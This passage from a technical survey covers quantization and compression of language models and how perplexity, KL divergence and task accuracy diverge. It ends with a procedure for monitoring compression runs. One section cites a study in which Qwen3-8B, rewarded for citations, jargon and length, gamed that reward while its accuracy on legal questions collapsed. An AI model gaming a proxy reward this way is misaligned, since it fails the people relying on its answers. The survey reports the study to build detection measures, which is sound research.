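The benefit depends heavily on the task. Lei and colleagues' Qwen model improved only from 72.3% to 73.9% on four short multiple-choice tasks, far less than on programming, and its score for calling software functions fell from 76.1% to 74.2%.

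Lei and colleagues also measured the output error of three methods before end-to-end training. Two of them had nearly equal average errors, 0.0605 and 0.0598 relative to the original outputs, but scored 31.3% and 52.3% on LiveCodeBench. The lattice method had a much lower error, 0.0482, but its score of 55.7% was only slightly higher than the better of those two.

In *End-to-End On-Device Quantization-Aware Training for LLMs at Inference Cost*, Tan, Song and colleagues (2025) ran OmniQuant, a block-wise method, and found that its local loss kept falling through several stages while perplexity fluctuated. At 2 bits, their end-to-end method reached a perplexity of 9.14 on Llama-3-8B, compared with 28.48 for OmniQuant. The exact advantage is uncertain because they report both 17.18 and 29.61 for their method on Llama-2-7B in what appears to be the same setting. OmniQuant also trains clipping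 ranges and rescaling factors instead of the weights.

Moving the weights less also limits the damage. For rotated Llama 3.1 8B weights, *Beyond 4 bits* reports a squared error of 25% for 2-bit rounding with one scale per 128 weights, but only 8% for an optimised codebook that encodes eight weights together. The weights therefore move by 50% and 28% of their length, respectively. YAQA, which also encodes weights jointly, scored 65.1% on question answering with this model without end-to-end training, compared with 62.4% for EfficientQAT's two stages. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, EfficientQAT scored higher, with 69.0% against YAQA's 66.0%.

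### Why block-wise fitting can still work after pruning

Wagner and colleagues found that block-wise fitting matched end-to-end adapter training after moderate pruning. This may be consistent with Xu and colleagues' results, because GPTQ fits one matrix at a time, and matrix-by-matrix fitting also did clearly worse in Wagner and colleagues' tests.

Pruning probably perturbed the weights less, too. For normally distributed weights, removing the smaller half gives a squared error of about 7% of their total squared size, compared with 19% for rounding to the best three-level grid. But the best 3-bit grid gives only 3.5%, so the size of the perturbation alone may not explain the difference. Block-wise fitting can make small corrections after pruning because the surviving weights can take any value, while quantized weights must stay on the grid, where at 2 bits the nearest alternative value is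 a large step away.

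## Choosing between perplexity, KL divergence and task accuracy

Most of the experiments so far use perplexity to evaluate the compressed model. But people use language models to answer questions, write code and follow instructions, and perplexity is only a proxy for how well a model does those things. Lowering the local loss may not lower perplexity, and even if it does, the model may not get better at these tasks.

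Local loss is often only weakly related to perplexity when it is used to compare parts of a model, as *Component Type, Not Reconstruction Error, Predicts Attention Quantization Sensitivity* found for attention matrices. Measuring perplexity directly avoids this problem but doesn't test whether perplexity tracks task accuracy.

### How a task can suffer while perplexity barely moves

Perplexity averages over every token, so it may barely change when a model gets worse at the few tokens a task depends on. Suppose a 1,000-token article contains two tokens that state facts, and compression lowers the model's probability for each of them from 0.9 to 0.3. If nothing else changes, the average negative log-probability rises by 2 ln(3)/1,000 ≈ 0.0022, so perplexity rises by about 0.2%. The model would probably get a question about either fact wrong after compression.

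Long answers make this worse. In a perplexity test, the model continues from a fixed, correct text, but when it writes an answer, it continues from its own output, including any mistakes. If compression gives each token an independent 1% chance of changing, a 10-token answer has a 90% chance of staying the same, but a 500-token chain of reasoning has only a 0.7% chance. Many changes are harmless, but one wrong digit can make everything after it wrong.

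Gains and losses on different tokens can also cancel. Suppose a text has two positions and the vocabulary has two tokens. The original model gives the correct token a probability of 0.6 both times, and two compressed versions give these probabilities:

| Model | First position | Second position | Perplexity | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.67 | 0 |
| Version A | 0.56 | 0.56 | 1.79 | 0.003 |
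| Version B | 0.784 | 0.4 | 1.79 | 0.084 |

The two versions have the same perplexity because 0.56 × 0.56 = 0.784 × 0.4. But B now prefers the wrong token at the second position, and its KL divergence is about 25 times A's.

Dutta and colleagues found a similar pattern in real quantized models. On WikiText2, the quantized models' per-token log-probabilities looked like the original's with symmetric noise added. Symmetric noise of any size leaves the average log-probability unchanged, so the perplexity doesn't change either.

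### Perplexity and lost facts

In *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, Sathyanarayanan and Xu (September 2026) measured how much factual knowledge models lose for a given rise in perplexity. They quantized the inputs to every linear layer of four models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. In most settings, they used 4 bits and first rotated the activations to spread out very large values. The tests included closed-book questions, which a model has to answer from memory.

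In 33 of 34 pairs of settings for the same model, the setting with the higher perplexity also lost more closed-book accuracy. Some settings were deliberately poor, which made the ranking easier. Perplexity was a less reliable guide to the size of the loss. In the best rotated version of each model, perplexity rose by 6% to 16%, while closed-book accuracy fell by 10% to 23% of its original value.

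Llama 3.2 3B answers 56.2% of the TriviaQA questions correctly before GPTQ quantizes its weights.

| Setting | Perplexity | TriviaQA points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.81 | 0 |
| 4-bit activations, tuned clipping | 8.36 | 5.9 |
| The same, plus 4-bit GPTQ weights | 8.74 | 13.3 |
| 4-bit activations, no clipping | 8.84 | 11.6 |
| Gaussian noise as large as the error without clipping | 8.94 | 36.1 |

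Adding 4-bit weights raised perplexity by only 0.38 but more than doubled the loss on TriviaQA.

The lost facts were mostly rare ones. Sathyanarayanan and Xu measured rarity by counting how many of the other three original models could answer each question. At the best 4-bit setting, models lost 43% to 51% of the correct answers that no other model gave. They lost only 6% to 9% of those that all three others gave, except Qwen3-1.7B, which lost 19%. The model's confidence in an answer did not explain this difference. Rare facts make up little of ordinary text, so losing them hardly affects perplexity.

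Sathyanarayanan and Xu conclude that perplexity ranks quantized models reliably only while the quantization error behaves like random noise. Without rotation, a few huge activations force a large step size, and every value smaller than half a step rounds to zero. At 4 bits, this zeroes 93% to 98% of the values entering the last matrix of the MLP, compared with 19% to 22% after a full rotation. On Qwen3-1.7B, an unrotated 6-bit version had a perplexity of 14.98 and lost 23.0 points on TriviaQA. A rotated 4-bit version had nearly the same perplexity, 14.19, but lost 11.7 points.

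The evidence for this rule is mixed. Only one of the four models showed such a gap on question answering, though two did when recalling information from a document in the prompt. The Gaussian row in the table also fits the rule poorly, because random noise did three times as much damage as quantization at about the same perplexity. When Sathyanarayanan and Xu kept the size of every individual error and randomised only its sign, the damage matched that of quantization. The damage therefore also depends on how the error is spread over the activations. Perplexity seems safest for comparing settings that make the same kind of error.

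Training on perplexity can also improve one ability while weakening another. On Qwen3-4B, a rotation trained on next-token loss lowered perplexity from 10.29 to 9.73. Accuracy at looking up a value in a list of random tokens fell by 6.2 points, while TriviaQA accuracy rose by 2.6 points.

### Layers that matter for mathematics

Some methods use perplexity to decide which layers get more bits. In July 2026, Wang, Xue and colleagues tested this choice on LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B in *Beyond Activation Alignment*. They quantized one layer at a time to 3 bits, left the others at full precision, and recorded the increase in WikiText2 perplexity and in loss on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and ARC-Challenge (science questions).

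Ranking the layers by their sensitivity gave almost unrelated orders for perplexity and mathematics, with a Kendall's rank correlation of −0.08 on LLaMA and 0.02 on Qwen. On LLaMA, only two layers were among the eight most sensitive in both rankings, the number expected by chance. The layers that mattered most for perplexity were near the input and output, while those that mattered for reasoning were spread through the middle.

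The mathematics and science rankings also agreed weakly with each other, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.08, so the results do not show that there is one set of "reasoning layers". The perplexity and science rankings had a higher correlation of 0.38 on Qwen. Noise in the single-layer measurements could explain part of the disagreement.

The study also did not compare perplexity with task accuracy. Wang and colleagues measured a token-level loss in every case, so the losses differed mainly in the text they were measured on. Measuring perplexity or KL divergence on worked mathematics solutions might therefore fix much of the problem. Their method for assigning bits combines the two losses, weighting mathematics at 0.7 and WikiText2 at 0.3. At an average of 3.5 bits, it kept 97.2% of LLaMA's overall accuracy and beat the best 3-bit baseline by more than 20 points on GSM8K. But it used half a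 bit more per weight than that baseline, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the mathematics loss.

### Tasks that follow perplexity

Some tasks track perplexity much better than others. In April 2026, Xu (2026), in *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics*, compared the two across low-rank versions of Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models. The strength of the correlation between perplexity and accuracy depended on the task:

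| Task | What the model has to do | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Choose the right ending for a passage | 0.77 |
| PIQA | Choose a practical solution | 0.75 |
| ARC-Easy | Answer an easier science question | 0.68 |
| ARC-Challenge | Answer a harder science question | 0.62 |
| WinoGrande | Decide what an ambiguous word refers to | 0.45 |
| BoolQ | Answer yes or no | 0.20 |

Xu gives three reasons for the differences. Most of these tasks score an option by adding up log-probabilities over several tokens, much as perplexity does, but BoolQ scores only one token. WinoGrande excludes questions that a model could answer from surface patterns in the wording, so fluency helps less. In tasks that require finding or inferring information, the right and wrong answers can be equally fluent.

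Multiple-choice accuracy can also stay the same while perplexity on the answers rises, if compression makes every option less likely by the same factor. These explanations are plausible, but six tasks that differ in several ways cannot show how much each contributes.

### Recovering perplexity without recovering accuracy

In *Language-Conditional Dequantization* (August 2026), Thomas repaired models that quantization had damaged in languages other than English. Thomas first quantized Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B to 3 bits with GPTQ, using English calibration data. This raised Qwen's perplexity by a factor of 1.35 in English and 4.37 in Arabic. Thomas then froze the quantized weights and trained a small low-rank correction for each of eight non-English languages, using next-token loss on 256 texts per language.

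On Llama, the corrections recovered an average of 69% of the perplexity gap between the quantized and original models. They recovered only 17% of the accuracy gap on GlobalMMLU, a multilingual set of exam questions. On Qwen, the figures were 63% and 28%, so accuracy recovery was higher than on Llama even though perplexity recovery was lower.

The conflict between perplexity and accuracy became clearer when different sets of layers were corrected. Correcting only the first half of Llama's layers recovered about 10 percentage points more of the perplexity gap than correcting all of them, averaged over four languages, but it recovered only 9.5% of the accuracy gap. Choosing by perplexity would therefore mean correcting only the first half, even though correcting all the layers gave better accuracy on exam questions.

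Thomas attributes the difference between the models to where the damage occurs, though two models are too few to establish this. Llama's largest relative errors are in layers 7 to 14 of 28, and Qwen's are in layers 18 to 30 of 36. Early errors pass through many later layers, and a small correction may restore fluent predictions without restoring the intermediate results needed to answer a question.

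Simpler factors could explain some of the gap. Thomas trained the corrections to lower perplexity, not to answer exam questions. The recovery also looks larger when measured in perplexity than in log perplexity. In Arabic, Llama's perplexity rose from 11.85 to 43.31 after quantization and fell to 18.10 after correction, which reverses 80% of the increase in perplexity but 67% of the increase in its logarithm. The quantized models also scored only about 30% in several languages, on questions where guessing gives 25%. A badly damaged model may need to improve a lot before its accuracy rises much above chance.

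### What KL divergence adds

Changes at different tokens cannot cancel out in KL divergence, but its size is hard to interpret. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) related KL divergence to the flip rate, the share of positions where the model's most likely token changes, in 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models.

For moderate compression, the flip rate grew roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. By that rule, YAQA's 30% reduction in KL divergence would prevent about 16% of flips, because √0.7 ≈ 0.84. The conversion factor also varied about fourfold between combinations of model and text. A large KL divergence can come from large changes in the predictions for a few tokens or small changes for many, and these cases produce different numbers of flips.

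Total variation is easier to interpret. At each position, it is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities. In the two-position example, it averages 0.04 for version A and 0.19 for version B. Across the 802 copies, the flip rate was typically 1.05 times the total variation.

Felicio also checked how often the copy with more flips scored lower on each measure, using only pairs whose flip rates differ by at least 10%. For KL divergence, this happened in 0.2% of pairs with the same model and text. Across different models and texts, it happened in 10.8% of pairs, compared with 1.3% for total variation. KL divergence therefore works well for comparing compressions of one model on one text, but KL figures from two papers may not be comparable.

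KL divergence and flip rate don't show whether the changes help or hurt accuracy. On Gemma 3 4B, magnitude pruning and Wanda produced the same KL divergence on GSM8K and nearly the same flip rate, but magnitude pruning lowered accuracy by 33.3 points while Wanda raised it by 4.8.

In *Displacement Is Not Direction*, Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026) tested 28 quantized versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41 of Devstral Small 2, a 24-billion-parameter coding model, on coding, mathematics, tool use and instruction following. Across all versions, the rank correlation between KL divergence and average score was −0.72 for Qwen and −0.86 for Devstral. Among the 16 or 17 versions closest to each original, it was 0.00 and −0.24, neither statistically distinguishable from zero. Perplexity also tracked average score across all versions but not among the closest ones.

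Nikolić and colleagues chose the cutoff for "closest" so that the remaining correlation was not significant, which makes the result partly circular. But the correlations were also weak, at −0.07 and −0.23, among versions that kept at least 99% of the original model's score. Scores in such a narrow range differ partly by chance, so a weak relationship could still exist, but it would be of little use for choosing between two good versions.

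If a benchmark has N questions, compression changes the score by (gains − losses)/N, where a gain is a question that only the compressed model gets right and a loss is one that only the original gets right. Suppose 20 of 200 answers change. With 10 gains and 10 losses the score stays the same, but with 4 gains and 16 losses it falls by 6 percentage points. Among the compressed versions closest to the originals, KL divergence predicted how many answers changed but not whether the changes raised or lowered the score.

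### Fitting the last block to the token probabilities

Logit-aware final-block quantization (*LFQ*; Lee, Yang and colleagues, May 2026) starts from ordinary block-wise quantization and is designed to preserve the predictions that matter in long answers. After the last block, a matrix called the unembedding or LM head converts the block's output into a score for every token, but the usual block loss leaves out this matrix.

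A small output error can therefore change the predicted token. In one of their examples, the last block should output (0.8, 0.2), but the quantized block outputs (0.7, 0.3). For an output (a, b), the unembedding matrix gives the first token a score of 0.5a + 0.5b and the second a score of 0.3a + b. The original output gives scores of 0.50 and 0.44, so the model picks the first token. The quantized output gives 0.50 and 0.51, so the model picks the second.

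Even if the loss includes the unembedding matrix, a squared error is inadequate because it counts an error in the score of a very unlikely token as much as an equal error in the score of a likely one. Suppose three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and −5. Raising either the second or the third score by 1 gives a squared error of 1. But raising the second, which ties it with the first, gives a KL divergence of 0.11, while raising the third gives only 0.0005.

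LFQ fits all blocks except the last in the usual way. It fits the last block by minimising the cross-entropy between the original model's token probabilities and the quantized model's. Because the original model's probabilities are fixed, this is equivalent to minimising KL divergence. The method can still run on a single graphics processor, because the gradients pass through only the last block and the unembedding matrix.

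Lee and colleagues argue that cross-entropy also favours keeping the same top token, but their example does not show this. Its two cases have different original probabilities, (0.6, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.1), so their cross-entropies are not comparable. KL divergence is lower in the case where the top token changes, at 0.08 against 0.23. A low KL divergence makes such changes less likely on average but does not rule them out.

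LFQ improved 23 of 24 scores for instruction following and mathematics on two Qwen2.5 models, across three block-wise methods and two bit-widths, though most of the gains were small. The table compares results with and without LFQ for FlexRound, a block-wise method that learns how to round the weights. AIME 2024 is a mathematics competition.

| Model and measure | Original | FlexRound | FlexRound with LFQ |
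|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at 3 bits, WikiText2 perplexity | 6.85 | 7.63 | 7.58 |
| Same model, MATH500 (mathematics) | 74.2% | 65.6% | 68.0% |
| L1-Qwen-7B-Max at 4 bits, MATH500 | 89.1% | 87.5% | 88.4% |
| Same model, AIME 2024, one answer per problem | 46.7% | 30.0% | 43.3% |
| Same model, AIME 2024, at least one of eight answers correct | 55.3% | 51.7% | 55.1% |

The jump from 30.0% to 43.3% is only four of 30 problems, so the smaller improvement with eight answers is better evidence. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct at 4 bits, FlexRound scored 81.35% on GSM8K. Adding the unembedding matrix to the loss raised the score to 81.58%, and switching to cross-entropy raised it to 81.80%. Using the new loss on the last two or three blocks did not consistently improve the score further.

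The same experiments included RILQ, which adds trained low-rank corrections to a quantized model. With FlexRound, RILQ lowered perplexity from 7.06 to 6.95 but also lowered GSM8K accuracy from 81.35% to 80.52%. LFQ left perplexity at 7.06 and scored higher than RILQ on GSM8K. The differences are small, but the version with lower perplexity again did worse on generated answers.

Training a compressed model on the actual next token can recover more performance per unit of compute than minimising KL divergence from the original model, which also requires running the original. *Beyond Retraining-Free MoE Compression* (Hyeon and Do, 2026) reports this result for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many parallel MLPs. Hyeon and Do removed or merged some of the experts, trained the models on 3,000 web texts and tested them on 28 benchmarks. A model without some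 of its experts may be unable to match the original's probabilities closely, so the result may not carry over to mild quantization.

### Measures for frequent checks and final acceptance

KL divergence from the original model on held-out text is the best default for frequent checks. It needs no answer key, uses every token, and detects changes that cancel out in perplexity. The same run of the model also provides total variation, the flip rate and perplexity with almost no extra computation. The text should cover the languages and kinds of material that users will give the model, and it should stay the same across checks so that the results are comparable.

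Numerical precision matters when the differences between models are small. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) reports that one 16-bit calculation gave a KL divergence of exactly zero for two different 8-bit models. For 3-bit and 4-bit models, every finite result was within 0.1% of the exact value. Felicio also found ties for the most likely token when using 16-bit scores, so computing the final scores and the divergence at 32 bits is safer.

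Final acceptance should depend on task accuracy. A high KL divergence is a good reason to reject a version early, but small differences in it are a poor basis for choosing between good versions. The tests should include long generated answers, questions about rare facts if users will rely on the model's memory, and every important language. Multiple-choice questions alone would miss much of the damage described here.

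Counting gains and losses question by question also shows whether a change in score could be due to chance. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers change. If each change is equally likely to be a gain or a loss, the change in score has a standard error of √100/1,000, or one percentage point. Chance alone would then rarely produce a fall of three points, but could easily produce a fall of half a point.

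## Detecting the divergence during training and responding to it

The direct way to detect decoupling is to measure the whole model's KL divergence during the run. Measuring the local loss on held-out text and keeping the checkpoint where it is lowest takes less compute, but detects only some failures.

### What a held-out local loss catches and misses

For low-rank compression of MLPs, *QuLoC* (Ni, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses the rule that needs less compute. It trains each compressed MLP separately for 1,500 steps on the original model's inputs, computes the local loss on validation text every 200 steps, and keeps the checkpoint with the lowest loss.

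This rule catches overfitting: when the loss on new text rises, it returns to an earlier checkpoint. But every MLP receives clean inputs, so the rule does not detect errors that build up across layers. It also does not detect any mismatch between the local loss and the model's predictions, because it applies the same loss to different text.

To reduce the accumulated errors, Ni and colleagues add 1,000 steps of end-to-end training and choose that stage's checkpoint by an end-to-end loss. The local stage still seems to help. When they compressed the last four MLPs of Qwen3.5-4B, average accuracy on three tasks was 63.4% with both stages and 62.5% with end-to-end training alone, though the local stage also meant more training. This test compares results with and without a local stage, so it can't show whether the checkpoint with the lowest local loss was the best starting point for end-to-end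 training.

In *From Attention Sensitivity to Layer Role*, HosseinpourFardi, Alihadi and colleagues (2026) report a case where a held-out local check failed badly. They quantized Mistral-7B with GPTQ to an average of 4.3 bits, then refined each block with a loss that compares its attention patterns and outputs with the original's. They accepted a refined block only if refinement lowered its loss on a held-out batch. In the first block, the local loss fell from 0.00185 to 0.00041 and the block passed the check, but the whole model's perplexity rose from 7.37 to 239.5. No other block's quantized weights had changed, so this update alone caused the increase.

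The first block was an unusually risky place to refine. Six of its seven matrices had only 2 bits per weight, and its average weight error was slightly larger than the weights, so a block of all zeros would have been closer to the original. Its errors also pass through all 31 later blocks. With 4 bits per weight throughout the model, the same refinement changed three blocks and raised perplexity from 7.00 to 11.39.

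These results come from one random seed, and the loss gives most of its weight to attention patterns instead of the usual squared output error. But perplexity still rose to 52.1 without the attention-pattern term. HosseinpourFardi and colleagues suggest that the refinement fitted noise in a small calibration set. Since the loss also fell on held-out text, I think a mismatched objective is more likely than overfitting alone, unless the single held-out batch was too small to reveal overfitting.

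### A monitoring procedure

A run needs four sets of text with no documents in common: the calibration data, text for the held-out local loss, monitoring text for the whole model, and a final test set. Part of the held-out text should come from a different source than the calibration data, which helps to separate overfitting from distribution shift. The monitoring text must stay the same throughout the run. The procedure is then:

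1. Record a baseline. Measure the original model's perplexity and task accuracy. Compress the model once with a simple method, such as GPTQ without further fitting, and record its KL divergence on the monitoring text. A more elaborate run has to beat this number.
2. During fitting, log the local loss and the held-out local loss at regular intervals.
3. Measure the accumulated error, with the compressed blocks running on their own activations.
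4. After each block, join the compressed blocks to the remaining original ones and measure KL divergence on the monitoring text. Do this for both the simple and the refined version of the new block, and keep the refined version only if its KL divergence is lower.
5. When all blocks are finished, measure the complete model on the monitoring text, and then once on the final test set.

Comparing the original model with itself before starting is a useful check. The KL divergence should be zero, and any other result points to a bug or a problem with numerical precision.

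Each logged local loss should be divided by the squared size of the original output. *The Devil Is in the Reconstruction Loss Scale* (Li, Wang and Yao, 2026) found that raw losses differ so much between stages of a quantization run that squared error optimises some stages much more strongly than others. A raw loss of 0.01 may be excellent in one block and poor in another. The accumulated error should be scaled the same way, because activations grow with depth.

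For quantization, the log should also include the share of weights that have moved to a different grid point. In an early version of their method, HosseinpourFardi and colleagues used such a small learning rate that no weight moved in 11 of 12 blocks. KL divergence then stays flat because the quantized weights have barely changed, which doesn't show that the refinement is safe.

Step 4 does not require the local loss to fall. In one 2-bit example, Zhao and colleagues' robust method raised the local loss by 1.8% on WikiText2, the calibration text, but lowered it by 15.1% on C4. A rule that rejects every increase on the calibration text would have rejected that change.

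The check after each block is still an approximation, because the later blocks have not been compressed yet. The version of a block that works best with the original later blocks may not work best once they are compressed too, so the complete model also needs to be checked in step 5.

### What the checks cost

A check on 64 sequences of 2,048 tokens uses 131,072 tokens. Running one check after each of 32 blocks uses about 4.2 million tokens, or 8.4 million if both versions of every block are tested. A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so 4.2 million tokens take about 7 × 10¹⁶ operations for an 8-billion-parameter model, or a few minutes on a current data-centre processor. By comparison, block-wise fitting of LLaMA-3-8B took Wagner and colleagues 1.4 hours.

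The finished blocks no longer change, so saving and reusing their output on the monitoring text roughly halves the computation for the checks. With 4,096 activations per token at 16 bits, the saved output takes up about 1.1 gigabytes.

The original model's predictions also need storage. Saving a 16-bit probability for each of 128,000 vocabulary entries at every position would take about 34 gigabytes. Saving the model's final activations instead takes 1.1 gigabytes, and multiplying them by the unembedding matrix recovers the scores.

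Checking while a block is being fitted takes more compute. Six checks in each of 32 blocks would use about 25 million tokens. A reasonable compromise is to check only in the first few blocks, in the blocks with the fewest bits, and in any block after which KL divergence rises unusually fast.

### Reading a log of six checks

Here is a constructed log from the fitting of one block:

| Check | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
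|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local loss | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| KL divergence | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

The local loss falls throughout, but KL divergence is lowest at check 4 and then rises. Decoupling happens around that check.

The correlation between the two rows is +0.92 over the whole run but −0.94 over the last three checks. The large early improvements dominate the whole-run figure and hide the later reversal, so a high whole-run correlation is not evidence that the last steps helped.

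### Rolling correlation and the regret gap

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) define two measures of this kind for reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions but rewarded it only for citations, legal jargon and length. The average reward rose from about −0.5 to 1.7 while accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%. Most of the trained model's responses contained no final answer, at least partly because they reached the length limit first.

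Their rolling correlation is the correlation between the proxy reward and the true reward over a window of 128. Their regret gap is

(gain in proxy reward) − α × (gain in true reward),

where both gains are smoothed and counted from the start of training. The constant α converts true reward into units of proxy reward. It is the covariance of the two rewards divided by the variance of the true reward, both measured over the first 10% of training. The gap stays at zero as long as the two rewards keep rising at the same relative rate. At the end of their run, the correlation was −0.02 and the gap was 1.10.

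Compression uses losses, so a gain becomes a reduction. If L is the local loss and K is the KL divergence, the regret gap at check t is

(L₁ − L_t) − α(K₁ − K_t).

The window also has to be much shorter. Reinforcement learning yields a pair of rewards for every response, while a compression check yields only one pair of numbers for the whole model. For the six-check log, a window of three checks is about the most one can use. Fitting α on the first three checks gives 3.75, and the results are:

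| Check | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling correlation | – | – | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.13 | −0.94 |
| Regret gap | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.24 |

The regret gap is already positive at check 4, although KL divergence is still improving. A positive gap means the goal has improved less than the early rate predicts, which is normal when returns diminish. Both measures should restart for each block because each block has its own scale.

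The early period may not be a safe reference either. In Sahoo and Shenk's run, accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50.0% at step 15 to 33.3% at step 45. The period used to fit α covers roughly the first 48 steps, so the proxy had probably stopped tracking the goal before that period ended.

Sahoo and Shenk also designed a score for how lawyerly a response looks, hoping that it would expose the problem. The score depended mostly on length, which also raised the reward, so the score climbed almost to its maximum as accuracy collapsed. They conclude that a diagnostic must be structurally independent of the proxy it monitors. A held-out local loss uses new text but the same formula as the training loss, so it is only partly independent.

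### Comparing the gradients directly

Gradients can reveal a turn as it happens, whereas a correlation can reveal it only afterward. A small gradient step on the local loss lowers KL divergence only if the gradients of the two have a positive inner product. Dividing the inner product by the lengths of both gradients gives their cosine, which lies between −1 and 1. On the earlier path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the cosine is 0.71 at the start, 0.45 a quarter of the way along, 0 at the halfway point, where decoupling happens, and −0.45 at three quarters.

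Comparing the gradients of the local loss and the KL divergence with respect to one block's weights measures the mismatch between the two losses for that block. Computing the KL gradient requires a backward pass through all later blocks, with their weights and many of their activations in memory. It takes roughly three times as much computation as a forward pass.

*On the Interaction Between Model Compression and Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) measures a similar cosine, between the gradients of the adaptation loss and a supervised loss, in compressed models that adapt to new data after deployment. As sparsity increases, the cosine falls below zero and becomes strongly negative, reaching its lowest value between 70% and 80% sparsity. For one adaptation loss on harder data, it is negative even at 1% sparsity. The same calculation can be used for local losses, but these figures don't apply to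 them because local losses are a different proxy. The paper sums the gradients over the whole data set and then computes one cosine, which should be less noisy than averaging the cosines of single examples.

Common optimisers such as Adam rescale the gradient, so it is better to compare the KL gradient with the actual change in the weights. Rounded weights either stay where they are or jump a whole grid step, and a gradient predicts the effect of large jumps poorly. So I would use this test only to investigate a suspicious block, and use KL divergence itself for routine checks.

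### False alarms

In a small sample, KL divergence can appear to start rising by chance. Suppose it rises by an average of 0.01 between two checks, and the rise varies between sequences with a standard deviation of 0.02. With 64 sequences, the standard error of the average is 0.02/√64 = 0.0025, so the rise is four standard errors from zero. With four sequences, the standard error is 0.01, and the rise could easily be due to chance. The calculation should count sequences instead of tokens, because tokens in the same sequence are not independent.

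Correlations over a few checks are even less reliable. Three pairs of unrelated, normally distributed numbers have a correlation of −0.94 or lower about 11% of the time, so the rolling correlation at check 6 would be weak evidence by itself.

The correlation can also mislead because both local loss and KL divergence usually fall early in a run, which makes it high whether or not the later steps help. A standard remedy is to correlate the changes between checks instead of the values, but in the six-check log this gives +0.98. The largest drops in local loss still coincide with the largest drops in KL divergence, and correlation doesn't depend on whether the changes are positive or negative on average.

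Pooling checks from different blocks can cause the opposite error. KL divergence tends to rise as more of the model is compressed, while the relative local loss falls within each block during fitting. The pooled correlation between the two can then be negative even if every update helps. Comparisons should stay within one block, with the earlier blocks held fixed.

The correlation can also fall towards zero while the goal is still improving, as in the benign form of Goodhart's law. The decision to stop should therefore depend on KL divergence itself. The local loss is more useful for finding out why KL divergence is rising. If both rise together, for example, there is no sign of decoupling, and the learning rate may be too high.

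### When to stop and which checkpoint to keep

A simple stopping rule uses patience, which is the number of checks without improvement that the run may continue:

- Save the weights at every check.
- Count an improvement only if KL divergence falls below the best value so far by at least two standard errors of the difference.
- Stop after two checks in a row without an improvement.
- Restore the checkpoint with the lowest KL divergence.

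If the standard error in the six-check log is 0.0025, an improvement has to be at least 0.005. Checks 2, 3 and 4 qualify but checks 5 and 6 do not, so the run stops at check 6 and restores check 4, with a KL divergence of 0.17. Keeping the checkpoint with the lowest local loss would select check 6, with a KL divergence of 0.20, and lose 0.03 of the 0.13 improvement made by check 4. Karwowski and colleagues use "drop height" for the amount of the goal lost after its peak. With a patience of one, the run would stop at check 5 and save some computation, but one noisy check could end a good run.

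A fixed threshold is an alternative. *Fixed-Point Masked Generative Modeling* (2026) selects the first checkpoint whose validation perplexity is more than 15% above its value before a new loss was added. Perplexity sometimes fell again later, but the diversity of the model's samples did not recover. This is a good reason to run a few task tests before accepting a late recovery in the monitored measure.

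If one block causes a sudden rise, going back to its simple version may be enough. If that version is also bad, the block probably needs more bits. HosseinpourFardi and colleagues tested a fixed rule for dividing bits among the matrices of Mistral-7B. At an average of 3.5 bits, perplexity was 32.3 when the rule could assign 2 bits to a matrix and 7.9 when every matrix had at least 3.

### Why the final test needs separate text

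Choosing checkpoints by their KL divergence on the monitoring text makes that measurement an optimization target too, which always makes the monitored result look better. Suppose six checkpoints are equally good in general, but their KL divergence on the monitoring text varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.002. The lowest of the six will be about 0.0025 below the average. If this happens in all 32 blocks and the effects add up, KL divergence will be about 0.08 lower on the monitoring text than on other text. The real effect is probably smaller because successive checkpoints resemble each other.

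The final test set should not be used to choose checkpoints, learning rates, bit-widths or calibration data. It should include the task tests that decide whether the compressed model is accepted. Anyone who adjusts the method after seeing a poor final result needs a new test set for the next attempt, because the old one has now influenced a choice.

### From symptom to remedy

Several causes can act at once, so after applying a remedy it is best to repeat the measurement that raised the alarm.

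| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Local loss falls but rises on held-out text from the same source | Overfitting | More calibration data, fewer steps, a lower learning rate or a penalty on large weight errors |
| Held-out local loss falls on the calibration source but rises on another | Distribution shift | Calibration text closer to the intended use, possibly including the model's own text |
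| Held-out local loss falls but KL divergence rises | The local loss misjudges which errors matter | Restore the best checkpoint, then try a loss-weighted objective |
| Matrix-local error stays low but accumulated error is large | Errors build up across layers | Fit at least half a block at a time, or partly correct inherited error |
| KL divergence jumps after one block | A harmful refinement, or too few bits | Go back to the simple version, or give the block more bits |
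| KL divergence is high throughout at 2 or 3 bits | Errors too large for the local approximation | End-to-end training, or more bits |
| Local losses and KL divergence rise together | Unstable optimisation | Restore the best checkpoint and lower the learning rate |
| Nothing changes during fitting | Weights never reach a new grid point | Set the learning rate relative to the grid step |
| Perplexity rises slightly but task accuracy falls sharply, as Sathyanarayanan and Xu found for closed-book questions | Damage to rare facts or a few important tokens | Add tests for the affected tasks, and use more bits if they fail |
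| Monitoring results are good but the final test is poor | Selection has fitted the monitoring text, or that text is unlike the test | Fresh, broader monitoring text and fewer choices based on it |
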